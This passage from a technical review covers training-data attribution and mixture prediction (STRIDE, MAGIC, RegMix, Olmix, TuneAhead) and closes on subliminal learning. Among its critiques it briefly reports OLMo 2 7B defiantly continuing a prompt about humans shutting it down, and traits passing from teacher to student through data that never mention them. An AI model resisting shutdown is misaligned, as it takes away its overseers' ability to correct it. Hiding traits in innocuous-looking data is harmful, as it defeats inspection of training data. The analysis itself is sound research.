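One explanation is that B has an influence of 0.4 and the others have none. Another is that A and F have 0.4 each and E has −0.4, which also reproduces all four measurements. The absolute influences add up to 0.4 in the first explanation and 1.2 in the second, so an L1 penalty selects the first. But if B and E both had an influence of 0.4, all four effects would be 0.4, and the same influences for A and F, or for C and D, would explain them equally well. Four measurements are enough here to identify one influential example but not two.

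In general, if $k$ examples have any influence, the number of measurements must be of the order of

$$K \sim k \log(n/k)$$

For $k$ = 50 and $n$ = 11.4 million, this is 50 × ln(228,000), or about 617, and STRIDE used 1,000. Because the size of the pool enters through a logarithm, a pool ten times as large would raise the figure only to about 730.

The formula leaves out a constant factor, and the guarantee behind it also requires the subsets to overlap very little. Berinde, Gilbert and colleagues (2008), in *Combining geometry and combinatorics*, proved a version for designs in which each item belongs to exactly $d$ subsets. They require any group of $m \le 2k$ items to belong, between them, to at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,d\,m$ different subsets. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the total error is at most four times the total weight outside the $k$ largest influences, so recovery is exact when only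 $k$ items have any influence. The bound grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1/6.

STRIDE's random design does not meet this condition, which allows two examples to share at most three subsets when $d$ = 10 and $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6. Most pairs share none, but 11.4 million examples form about 65 trillion pairs, and more than 60 million of those are expected to share four or more. Recovery may still work for most sets of influential examples, since the theorem's guarantee covers even the worst set, but 617 is only a rule of thumb here.

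It is also uncertain whether only so few examples matter. STRIDE typically gave about 55 pre-training texts a nonzero influence on a target, but a penalty set at 80% of its maximum will produce short lists however many texts actually matter. In fine-tuning on FLAN, by contrast, STRIDE gave about 33,000 of the 100,000 examples a nonzero influence on a typical target, and for that many the formula requires about 37,000 subsets.

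Earlier evidence on sparsity is mixed too. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) applied compressive sensing to Shapley values, which average the gain from adding an example over every order the examples could be added in. For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the 367 largest values made up half of the total, so the values were only mildly concentrated.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) gives an error bound for L1 regression on models actually trained on subsets. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, which must be on the order of $k \log n$. The recovery step in STRIDE is therefore well established, and the method's novelty is the source of its measurements.

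### What an adjustment measures

According to Dagli and colleagues, each adjustment estimates how the loss on a target would change "if we had retrained on only this subset". But the fidelity loss compares the adjusted model's predictions with the subset's own texts and doesn't use a retrained model, so it is the ordinary loss for further training, applied to a few added parameters.

The two quantities can even have opposite signs. Each subset contains 1% of the pool, and a language model trained from scratch on 1% of its data would have a higher loss than the full model on almost any target. Each adjustment instead starts from the full model and is trained to lower its loss on the subset's texts, which is closer to a little extra training on those texts than to training on them alone. This also resembles a gradient method. If an adjustment is initialized at zero, its first update follows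 the average gradient of a few texts from the subset, and the resulting change in a target's loss is approximately a TracIn score computed from the added parameters alone.

When the pool is large, an adjustment also reflects very little of its subset. Dagli and colleagues list 10,000 training steps, each using two texts from each of eight subsets. This comes to 160 texts per subset, but each subset of the largest pool contains 114,000. At least 98% of that pool never enters the fidelity loss. Sparse recovery is supposed to identify an influential text by its effect on all ten subsets that contain it, but a text that training never used cannot have that effect. In fine-tuning, the problem is much smaller, because the same settings would use about 80% of a pool of 100,000 texts at least once.

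The small number of parameters limits the measurements further. If each subset has only 32 numbers of its own and the adjustments are small, all 1,000 measurements for a target are approximately weighted sums of the same 32 quantities, so they contain much less information than 1,000 real training runs. On the 286-million-parameter model, cutting $r$ from 32 to 4 lowered the LDS only from 0.158 to 0.126. Presumably most of the score comes from broad features of the texts, such as their topics, and little from the effects of individual texts.

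Replacing 1,000 training runs with one frozen model still saves a great deal of computation, and a new target needs only forward passes (predictions without gradients) and a regression. Dagli and colleagues test the influence scores from the regression, which leaves open whether the adjusted models behave like retrained ones. Researchers could test this directly by training real models on a few dozen of the subsets and comparing their losses with those of the adjusted models.

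### Accuracy in pre-training and fine-tuning

The pre-training experiments used four small language models trained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. For each model, Dagli and colleagues computed the LDS on 500 targets and 256 subsets, each containing 30% of the data. The scores here are plain correlations, not multiplied by 100.

| Method | 286M parameters | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
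| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| AirRep, refitted to pre-training data | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not feasible |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

STRIDE has the highest score at every size, though its lead over AirRep is modest. That lead might shrink with a better-fitted AirRep, since Dagli and colleagues refitted it on 500 short fine-tuning runs, while Sun and colleagues used 10,000. All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranking of subsets, although random seeds may cause some of the rest. TF-IDF, which compares texts by the words they share, scores about half as high as STRIDE.

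It is unclear which real results these predictions were ranked against. Dagli and colleagues call the 256 subsets retraining subsets, but they describe a separate group of small experiments as the ones where direct retraining was feasible. By a rough estimate, training the largest model 256 times on 30% of its data would take most of a year on the single GPU they report using. If the reference results came from a shortcut instead of actual retraining, the LDS is weaker evidence about real pre-training.

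Another pre-training test compared how much a target's log-probability changed after one gradient step on its highest-scoring texts and after one step on random texts. The difference was never larger than 0.0125 per token. It was negative in ten of twelve comparisons, which Dagli and colleagues interpret as a success for STRIDE. By their own formula, however, a negative difference means the chosen texts helped less than random ones, so either the formula has the wrong sign or the result is evidence against STRIDE.

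The small experiments provide clearer evidence because they used retrained models. STRIDE had the highest LDS of the methods tested on handwritten digits and on a medical dataset about Parkinson's disease. On CIFAR-10 it came third, behind LoGra and TracIn. Removing STRIDE's top-ranked examples and retraining lowered the probability of the original prediction much more than removing random examples did on the digits, the medical data and a set of clothing images.

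For fine-tuning, Dagli and colleagues followed the protocol of Sun and colleagues on the same four datasets. The table also includes the larger version of LoGra, which Sun and colleagues tested but which is missing from the STRIDE comparison.

| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, 1,152 numbers per example | 0.1332 | 0.0687 | 0.1016 | 0.2476 | 0.1378 |
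| LoGra, 18,432 numbers per example | 0.1975 | 0.1238 | 0.1488 | 0.2682 | 0.1845 |
| AirRep | 0.2111 | 0.2258 | 0.1514 | 0.4608 | 0.2623 |
| STRIDE | 0.1932 | 0.2426 | 0.1611 | 0.3995 | 0.2491 |

AirRep leads on FLAN and SafeRLHF, and STRIDE leads on Alpaca and Tulu. On FLAN, STRIDE is fourth, behind AirRep, the larger LoGra and the gradient-based method DsDm (0.1967). AirRep's overall result is more impressive because its encoder was not trained on these examples, while STRIDE learned its adjustments on each dataset separately.

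The scores for AirRep and the smaller LoGra match those of Sun and colleagues to the last digit, so Dagli and colleagues probably copied them and ran only STRIDE themselves. For SafeRLHF they list five evaluation subsets, compared with 100 in the earlier work. A ranking of five items is very coarse, so the gap on that dataset could easily be larger or smaller than it looks.

### Leaked test questions

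If a benchmark question leaks into the training data, an investigator wants to know whether the leak affected the model's answer. Dagli and colleagues built a test for this by fine-tuning a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on web text mixed with problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They leaked 22, 45 or 68 problems, with 100 copies of each, and trained three models at each level. The models solved 82% to 90% of the leaked problems but about 10% to 12% of the rest. The models had evidently memorised most of the leaked problems without getting better at mathematics.

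AirRep, as released by Sun and colleagues, ranked a leaked copy among its ten highest-scoring training examples for 92% of the leaked problems. The rate was 89.8% for problems the model had memorised and 94.2% for those it had not. An effect of training should be stronger for the memorised problems, but AirRep found leaked copies about equally often for both kinds because a leaked copy has the same text as the question. A high AirRep score is therefore evidence that the text was in the training set, but it doesn't show whether the text changed the model.

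STRIDE's scores do depend on the model, but it found far fewer leaks. A leak counted as found if its copy had one of the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores. LoGra found 62% of the leaks, STRIDE 33%, and the two together 74%, compared with about 1% for random choice. Counting the lowest scores makes sense for LoGra, which can assign strongly negative influence. But STRIDE's scores in this test were never negative, so its 100 lowest were zeros, and a copy could count as found even if STRIDE had assigned it no influence.

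The size of STRIDE's scores did not reveal a leak either. In one model, the score of the highest-scoring training example averaged 7.44 for leaked problems and 7.07 for problems that had not leaked. The leaked copies averaged only 1.00. Each copy was one of a hundred, so its separate effect may have been small, but an investigator who looked only at the highest-scoring examples would often have missed it.

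Matching words may also affect STRIDE's rankings. When Dagli and colleagues gave the language model OLMo 2 7B the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", it continued defiantly. The training text that STRIDE ranked as most influential was advice to federal contractors about a government shutdown.

### Exact measurements for many targets

Researchers can also reduce the number of measurements without imitating training. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC differentiates through a real training run to find how a target would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example. One pass through the run covers all the training examples, but each target needs its own pass, which takes an amount of compute comparable to training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes when there are many targets.

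Differentiation is linear, so a pass on the sum of two targets' losses returns the sum of their influence vectors, and the same holds for any weighted combination. After a few such passes, the method estimates each target's vector as the closest combination of the measured ones, which requires one additional calculation through the run per pass. If two targets have influence vectors (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0), a single pass on their sum gives (9, 3, 0), from which the method recovers both exactly. If the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the same procedure wrongly gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for each.

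The method therefore relies on similarities in how different targets depend on the training data, whereas STRIDE relies on each target depending on few examples. Chen and colleagues developed two rules for choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error, so targets with large influences dominate. SPELL gives every target equal weight, as the LDS does. Each rule outperformed the available alternatives on its own measure, both for a CIFAR-10 classifier and for a 92-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories.

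These measurements come from the actual training run, so they avoid the doubt about what STRIDE's adjustments represent. But they describe the effect of very small changes in weight, and they require a run that is exactly repeatable and differentiable end to end. Combining targets also does not prevent the numerical overflow that Lee and colleagues encountered when they applied MAGIC to a full run.

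## Predicting results from the mixture of data sources

STRIDE saves compute by imitating its fitting runs. For pre-training, researchers can also save compute by doing a few small, real runs, provided they describe the data much more coarsely. They usually describe it by its mixture, which is the share of training tokens from each source, such as web pages, code or books. A corpus with 17 sources is then described by 17 numbers that add up to 1, even if it contains many millions of documents.

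When the simulator's only inputs are the weights of a few data sources, dozens or hundreds of small runs are enough to learn how the loss depends on them. However, the simulator can't predict anything about single documents. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that using one weight per source, instead of a separate probability for every example, gives all the examples in a source the same probability, so no mixture can isolate one of them. The prediction also stays the same if a developer replaces half of the web pages with better ones but keeps each source's share the same.

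Raising one source's share of the mixture lowers the share of at least one other, so the effect attributed to a source depends on what it replaces. Suppose a linear predictor of the loss has coefficients of 3.1 for web pages, 3.6 for code and 3.9 for patents. Moving ten percentage points from web pages to code raises the predicted loss by 0.1 × (3.6 − 3.1) = 0.05, while moving them from patents to code lowers it by 0.03.

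### The RegMix procedure

Several later methods build on the procedure that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, tested on 17 sources from the Pile, an open collection of text for pre-training:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures, roughly in line with how much text each source has, so that small sources rarely get large shares.
2. Train a separate proxy model with one million parameters on a billion tokens of each mixture.
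3. Measure each proxy's loss on a target, in this case held-out text from Pile-CC, the web pages in the Pile.
4. Fit a regression that predicts this loss from the 17 shares.
5. Predict the loss for a very large number of new random mixtures and average the 100 best. A million predictions take less than ten seconds.
6. Train the large model on that average mixture.

Liu and colleagues chose loss on web text as the target because, across 64 models with a billion parameters each, it tracked most benchmark scores more closely than loss on any other source. They had expected loss on Wikipedia to be the best predictor.

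They estimate that the 512 proxies took about 2% of the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. This is probably too low, because their parameter counts leave out the embeddings, which make up a large part of a very small model. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) examined the public code and found that the proxies had closer to 15 million parameters.

A billion-parameter model trained on the mixture RegMix chose averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks. The mixture the Pile's creators picked by hand scored 45.1, and DoReMi, an earlier automatic method that used about ten times as much compute, scored 46.8. Training on web pages alone, which requires no search, also scored 46.8. RegMix therefore clearly improved on the hand-picked mixture, but its advantage over web pages alone was much less clear. Its mixture also beat the best of the 64 random mixtures,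 averaging 49.0 against 47.9 on the 13 benchmarks common to both tests.

### Forms of the predictor

Let $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ be the shares of $m$ data sources in a mixture. A linear predictor, $\sum_j \beta_j p_j$, can rank random mixtures fairly well but is useless for choosing the best one, because its lowest value is always at 100% of the source with the smallest coefficient. The main alternatives use different nonlinear functions of the shares.

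The log-linear form predicts the result on task $i$ as

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp\Big(\sum_{j} a_{ij}\, p_j\Big)$$

where $c_i$ is a floor that the loss can approach but not cross. Each further point of a helpful source lowers the loss by less than the one before. The exponential leaves the order of mixtures unchanged, however, so for any single task the best mixture is still one source. Balanced mixtures appear only when one adds up the predictions for several tasks that benefit from different sources.

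The form that worked best in RegMix was gradient-boosted trees, which ProxySPEX also uses:

$$\hat f(p) = \sum_{t} T_t(p)$$

Each tree $T_t$ groups mixtures by thresholds, such as whether code makes up more than 20%, and assigns a constant to each group. Trees can represent almost any interaction, but they have to learn those interactions entirely from the runs.

A Gaussian process predicts the result of a new mixture from the results of similar ones, and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. If $y$ holds the results of the tried mixtures (minus their mean), $G$ the similarities between those mixtures, $k(p)$ their similarities to the new mixture $p$, and $s^2$ the noise, then

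$$\mu(p) = k(p)^\top (G + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(p) = k(p,p) - k(p)^\top (G + s^2 I)^{-1} k(p)$$

The similarity between two mixtures usually falls off exponentially with the squared distance between them. Far from every mixture that has been tried, the prediction $\mu$ is close to the average result and its uncertainty $\sigma$ is large.

Finally, a quadratic form gives each pair of sources its own term:

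$$\hat f(p) = \sum_{j} \beta_j p_j + \sum_{j<k} \beta_{jk}\, p_j p_k$$

A negative $\beta_{jk}$ means that training on both sources gives a lower loss than the linear part predicts. In an invented example, the loss is 3.0 after training on web pages alone and 3.4 after training on scientific papers alone, and the pairwise coefficient is −2.0.

| Web pages | Papers | Linear part | Pairwise term | Predicted loss |
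|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 20% | 3.08 | −0.32 | 2.76 |
| 60% | 40% | 3.16 | −0.48 | 2.68 |
| 40% | 60% | 3.24 | −0.48 | 2.76 |
| 0% | 100% | 3.40 | 0 | 3.40 |

A developer using only the linear part would drop the papers. With the pairwise term, the best mixture contains 40% papers. Papers are worth including only if the pairwise coefficient is larger in magnitude than the gap between the two pure losses, which is 0.4 here.

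### What the pairwise terms mean

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, fitted the quadratic form to RegMix's 512 runs. Statisticians have long used this form for recipes, where the proportions of the ingredients must also add up to one. An L1 penalty kept 63 of the 136 possible pairs, and 51 of those had negative coefficients. The four strongest paired web pages with arXiv papers (−2.62), biomedical articles (−2.36), court opinions (−2.31) and code (−2.24). Mao and Du conclude that a source's value depends on the other sources in the mixture, since papers and code look unhelpful on their own but help alongside web text. The largest positive coefficient was for mathematics problems and biomedical abstracts (+1.62), and the paper suggests that the sources in such pairs are redundant or compete with each other.

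There is a duller explanation for at least part of the pattern. Because the shares add up to 1,

$$p_1^2 = p_1 - \sum_{j \neq 1} p_1 p_j$$

The target in these runs is the loss on web text. If that loss drops steeply with the first few percent of web pages and then levels off, its curve has a positive squared term in the web share. The quadratic form can represent this term only as a higher coefficient for web pages and a negative interaction between web pages and every other source. Mao and Du found a pattern close to this, with only a moderate coefficient for web pages and notable negative interactions between web pages and ten other sources. Diminishing returns from web text would produce the same signs even if papers and code had no special benefit.

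The separate coefficients also need caution, particularly those for small sources, which RegMix's sampling rarely gave a large share of the mixture. Enron emails had the most favourable coefficient. Taken literally, it predicts that a model trained only on corporate email would do better on web text than one trained on any other single source. This extrapolates far beyond the runs, and Mao and Du warn against such a reading. The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' linear fit, in which a small collection of philosophy papers seemed to help with every other source.

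### Which form to fit, and to how many runs

Chen and colleagues compared the forms on equal terms using Olmix, which the Allen Institute for AI developed while building its language model Olmo 3. They divided a web corpus into 24 topics and trained 128 proxies with 30 million parameters each. With 25 runs, BiMix, a sum of power laws $\sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j^{-\alpha_{ij}}$, fitted held-out mixtures best. The log-linear form fitted best from 75 runs upwards, and with 118 runs, the most tested, its predictions correlated with the real results at about 0.80. Boosted trees needed more than 118 runs to fit well.

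Chen and colleagues then fitted every form to all 128 runs and trained a billion-parameter model on each recommended mixture. The log-linear form again performed best, based on an average over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering.

The number of runs probably explains why earlier papers each found a different form to be best. RegMix had 512 runs for 17 sources, and its trees reached a rank correlation of 0.98 on new mixtures, compared with 0.90 for a linear fit. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) used only RegMix's 64 models of one billion parameters each, and held some of them back for testing. On the held-out models, the average error was 6.5% for trees, 7.0% for the log-linear form and 3.0% for BiMix.

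The number of runs needed to find a good mixture grows only linearly with the number of sources. Chen and colleagues recommend at least $3(m+1)$ runs for the log-linear form with $m$ sources, which is 75 for 24 topics and would be 54 for RegMix's 17 sources. They also found that fitting a separate predictor for each task and averaging the predictions works better than fitting the average directly. This makes sense because optimizing a single log-linear predictor of the average would put the whole mixture on one topic unless another constraint prevented it.

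The mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best one to train on. A search over many mixtures tends to pick one whose loss the predictor underestimates. Chen and colleagues got better models by penalizing mixtures that were further from the natural proportions of the data.

Developers often add and revise sources, and refitting after each change would require many more proxy runs. Olmix can keep the unchanged sources' shares fixed relative to one another and search only over their combined share and the shares of the changed sources. Over five updates, ending with 64 sources and topics, this achieved 95% of the improvement from full refitting with 74% fewer proxy runs.

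### Choosing informative runs

Most of these methods draw their mixtures at random. A Gaussian process allows a more deliberate choice, because its uncertainty shows where another run would be most informative. Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *MixAtlas*, used one for models that take in images and text. After some initial runs, each new proxy uses the mixture with the highest value of

$$\mu(p) + \kappa\, \sigma(p)$$

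where $\mu$ is the predicted benchmark score and $\kappa$ sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose mixture A has a predicted score of 50 with an uncertainty of 1, and mixture B has 49 with an uncertainty of 3. With $\kappa = 1$ the totals are 51 and 52, so B goes next.

Wen and colleagues used 50 proxy runs to choose the weights of five types of training task and 200 to choose the weights of ten kinds of image. They allowed a version of RegMix the same number of runs in each case, then applied the resulting mixtures to models with seven billion parameters.

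| Model and what was weighted | Equal weights | RegMix | MixAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, training tasks | 46.7 | 46.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2, kinds of image | 37.2 | 40.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, training tasks | 49.8 | 52.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5, kinds of image | 41.0 | 46.8 | 47.2 |

MixAtlas has the highest average each time, but with large trade-offs between benchmarks. Two benchmarks that involve reading text in images account for about three quarters of its seven-point lead over RegMix in the second row. In the third row, it scored 61.7 on the general benchmark MMBench, against 72.8 for RegMix. The second and fourth rows come from different base models, yet their MixAtlas scores agree to within 0.1 on seven of the ten benchmarks, so one set may contain an error.

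It is also hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from using uncertainty, because the RegMix version fitted boosted trees, which probably need more than 50 runs.

One can also choose all the mixtures in advance. For the quadratic form, the variance of a prediction depends on which mixtures one tries but not on how the runs turn out. Mao and Du therefore look for the set of mixtures that minimises the average variance over all possible mixtures, which is proportional to

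$$\mathrm{tr}\big[(Z^\top Z)^{-1} W\big]$$

Each row of $Z$ holds the source shares for one run and their pairwise products, and $W$ contains the products of these terms, averaged over all mixtures. Since nobody knows beforehand whether the pairwise terms will matter, the method averages the logarithm of this quantity for the linear and quadratic forms. The resulting designs differ greatly from RegMix's. Most shares are 0 and most of the others are close to 0.5 or 1, so a typical run uses one source or an even split of two.

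In simulations, about 350 such runs ranked mixtures as well as RegMix's 512. Mao and Du put the saving at about 25%. They trained no new models for this test but generated the runs' results from their own fitted quadratic surface, with added noise, so they assumed that the quadratic form is right. If the real loss drops steeply over the first few percent of a source, runs at 0, 0.5 and 1 would miss it. The saving is also small compared with what the Olmix rule implies for the log-linear form, though that rule comes from different data and larger proxies.

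### Changing the mixture during training

RegMix uses only the final loss of each proxy and recommends one mixture for the whole run. *RegMix-D* also uses the losses along the way. It divides each proxy run into intervals and fits

$$\hat\ell_{k+1} = f(t_k,\, p,\, \ell_k)$$

where $t_k$ is the training step at the start of the interval, $\ell_k$ the loss at that point and $p$ the mixture. At each of five switch points, the method searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss at the next one. This is the same kind of step-by-step prediction that Simfluence makes for single examples.

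In the offline version, a developer works out the entire schedule before training by feeding each predicted loss into the next prediction. In the online version, the developer measures the loss at each switch point. A large model has a lower loss than a proxy at the same stage, so the method first multiplies the measured loss by $(P_{\text{target}}/P_{\text{proxy}})^{0.05}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters. For a target a thousand times larger than the proxy, the factor of 1.41 turns a loss of 2.5 into about 3.5.

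The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks for a billion-parameter model trained on the Pile.

| Method | 128 proxy runs | 512 proxy runs |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix | – | 47.41 |
| RegMix-D, offline | 47.93 | 48.09 |
| RegMix-D, online | 48.15 | 48.44 |

The gain is at most one point, but it is fairly consistent. All 26 variants in the tests of design choices beat RegMix, and a quarter of the proxy runs was enough.

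Every proxy kept one mixture from start to finish, so the runs used to fit the predictor contain no examples of a switch. After a switch, the model's current loss reflects earlier data that the new mixture doesn't describe, and, as with Simfluence, that loss doesn't show what the model has learned. The search also covers only the next interval, so it would pass over a mixture that temporarily raises the loss on web text but leads to a better final model.

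### Two kinds of transfer

Every simulator in this family has to generalize from the mixtures it was fitted on to new ones, and from the proxy to the large model. The first kind of generalization is easy to test by holding back some proxy runs, and it has mostly worked well. Even when Liu and colleagues treated 100 websites as separate sources of web text and trained 1,000 proxies, their tree-based simulator reached a rank correlation of 0.995 on new mixtures.

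The second transfer assumes that a mixture that beats another in a small model also beats it in a large one, which Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. Their evidence looks strong, since predictions fitted to the smallest proxies had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the real losses of 64 models with one billion parameters each, and RegMix's mixture kept its advantage over the hand-picked one in models with seven billion parameters. When Chen and colleagues trained proxies and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures, the rank correlation was 0.73 for proxies with one million parameters and roughly 0.89 or higher for those with 15 million or more. If RegMix's proxies were really closer to 15 million parameters, the two results agree fairly well.

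Both studies trained their models with settings chosen in advance, but in practice developers tune the settings of a large run to its data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tuned the settings of models with up to a billion parameters to each of 23 datasets in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* Ten of the datasets differed in their mixture of sources, and the others in filtering, deduplication or origin. When the small proxy models were trained at ordinary learning rates, their ranking of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking of the tuned models. A slight change in the learning rate was enough to reverse the order of two datasets.

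To see why, consider a single training step with learning rate $\eta$. If $g$ is the gradient on the training data, $g'$ the gradient on the target and $H'$ the Hessian of the target loss, the target loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, g' \cdot g + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H' g$$

Suppose $g' \cdot g$ is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, and $g^\top H' g$ is 12 for A and 2 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0094 and B by 0.0079. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.04 and B by 0.07, so the order flips.

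Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies with learning rates ten to a hundred times smaller than usual. This makes the proxies worse, but the rank correlation between their results and those of the tuned large models rose above 0.92. At such rates, the first-order term dominates the change in loss, and this term is the same product of gradients that TracIn uses.

Even a high rank correlation does not guarantee that the best mixture stays the same. Random mixtures include many poor ones, and a simulator can get a good score largely by placing those at the bottom. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found that the best mixture shifts with size. They studied mid-training, a later stage of pre-training that relies on higher-quality data, and fitted

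$$L(p, M) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{\big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, p_j\big)^{\alpha_i} M^{\beta_i}}$$

where $M$ is the model's size and $t_{ij}$ the proportion of hidden topic $i$ in source $j$. Since each topic has its own exponent $\beta_i$, some terms shrink faster than others as the model grows, and the best shares move. In their fit, larger models needed more general knowledge and less mathematics and code.

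The test model had 55 billion parameters, with 1.2 billion active for any one token. A hand-designed mixture scored 0.496, a mixture optimised on small models and copied over scored 0.514, and the size-aware mixture scored 0.532. The copied mixture achieved half of the size-aware mixture's gain over the hand-designed one. But the copied mixture came from a different method, so size may not account for all of the remaining gain.

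Dai and Zheng made a cleaner comparison. They fitted one formula to small models and used it to find two mixtures, the best one for the small scale and the best one for the large scale. The second produced better large models. Their explanation is that a model has room for only so many specialised skills. Raising the share of code makes rare coding skills more worth learning and leaves less room for rare legal facts, which is also why sources interact even when their content has little in common. The predicted loss on source $i$ is

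$$L_i = c_i\, x_i^{-b_i} + A_i (D p_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the capacity that training devotes to the source, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. This capacity depends on the whole mixture and the size of the model. The first two terms shrink at different rates as models and datasets grow, so the best mixture changes. The formula has five coefficients per source. Its average error on RegMix's 64 large models was 1.5%, lower than that of any other form tested.

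Copying a mixture to a larger model is still a reasonable shortcut when the increase in size is small. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture found on an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model. For larger increases, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes Gaussian processes that also take model size as an input, so the simulator can learn how the ranking of mixtures changes with size.

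The two scales also differ in how much they repeat data. A proxy trained on three billion tokens rarely has to repeat code. But if code makes up 5% of the available text and a mixture assigns it 40% of a training run as long as the whole corpus, the large model will go through all of the code eight times. The simulator cannot predict any harm from this repetition because the shares are the same in both runs. Chen and colleagues instead limit the search to mixtures that use no source more than a set number of times.

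## Predicting what a new dataset will do before fine-tuning

Mixture simulators predict the result of combining known sources in new proportions. But before fine-tuning, developers often want to know whether a dataset that no earlier run has used will raise a benchmark score or give the model an unwanted habit. AirRep can rank such datasets for a given test example, but it cannot predict a score or the frequency of a behaviour.

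Some methods for this task learn from records of earlier fine-tuning runs, as other simulators do. Others examine the existing model or ask a language model to read the data, without learning from any training runs. These are worth comparing with simulators because they can be used to predict the same thing with far less preparation.

### Benchmark scores from statistics and a short probe

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned fine-tuning run with 24 numbers. Fourteen are statistics of the dataset, such as its size, the share of near-duplicates, the share of texts with unusual embeddings, and the perplexity, which measures how badly the existing model predicts the texts. The other ten come from a probe, a trial run of 100 training steps, and include the starting loss, the slope and variance of the loss during the probe, the size of the gradients, and how much small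 random changes to the parameters raise the loss.

Gradient-boosted trees then predict the benchmark score from the 24 numbers. The trees are the learned part, and their labels come from over 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. The runs differed in data, learning rate and batch size, and all used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The label for each run was its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, averaged over three seeds.

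The table gives the root-mean-square error on held-out runs, in percentage points, and the shares of predictions within one point and within three points of the real score.

| Method | Information used | Error | Within 1 point | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stop extrapolation | Validation loss during the probe | 7.43 | 11.2% | 32.8% |
| Domain proxy | Perplexity of the data | 6.58 | 8.6% | 32.8% |
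| TuneAhead, statistics only | 14 dataset statistics | 3.50 | 14.9% | 49.3% |
| TuneAhead, probe only | 10 probe measurements | 3.38 | 19.8% | 55.6% |
| Early dynamics | Slope of the loss during the probe | 3.33 | 29.9% | 67.5% |
| ProxyLM | Scores of small proxy models | 2.11 | 40.7% | 85.8% |
| TuneAhead | All 24 numbers | 1.47 | 50.0% | 95.1% |

The slope of the loss alone worked as well as all ten probe measurements together, so most of the improvement comes from combining the probe with the dataset statistics. Doubling the probe to 200 steps hardly helped, raising the share of predictions within two points from 82.5% to 82.8%.

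TuneAhead's error of 1.47 points is small compared with the differences between these runs. The reported figures imply that the actual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, and only 44% of the runs scored above 50% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. TuneAhead is therefore presumably predicting largely how badly a run damages the model. That is useful for screening. With a cut-off of 55%, it would have sent 36.1% of the held-out runs to full training, kept 94.5% of the runs that actually passed, and saved 58.4% of the compute (not counting the fitting runs). But with a cut-off of 70%, more than two thirds of the runs it selected fell short. And if its errors are independent and roughly normal, it would rank two datasets correctly only about two times in three when their actual scores differ by one point.

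The held-out runs were also fairly similar to the fitting runs. Luo and colleagues made their datasets from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly by taking subsets, selecting subjects, adding wrong labels and generating similar examples. They then split the runs at random, so a held-out dataset may well have had close relatives among the fitting runs. A dataset from an entirely new source would be a harder test. (They give the number of held-out runs as 370, but the percentages in their breakdowns imply 268.)

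TuneAhead needs new fitting runs for each new base model. Its error was 5.02 points with 400 runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 points with 450 runs of Qwen2-0.5B. It was still more accurate than ProxyLM, whose errors were 6.76 and 4.00 points, though by a smaller margin on Qwen2-0.5B.

TuneAhead also divides each prediction into contributions from the 24 numbers. For one run that it correctly predicted would fail, the largest contributions came from an unstable loss and many near-duplicates and outliers. Luo and colleagues then lowered the learning rate, changed the optimizer's settings, and removed duplicates and outliers, and the score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. Because they made all these changes at once, the result doesn't show which of the suggested causes had actually lowered the score.

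None of the 24 numbers measures the content of the examples. The wrong career advice that Paulo and colleagues used is presumably fluent and varied, so its statistics would look normal. A model can also give terrible advice without scoring any lower on MMLU.

### Traits that the text does not mention

A person who read the career advice would notice that it was bad, but subliminal learning lacks even that clue. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a student model picking up a trait from its teacher through data that do not explicitly mention the trait. In a typical demonstration, a model with a strong preference for some animal writes sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference.

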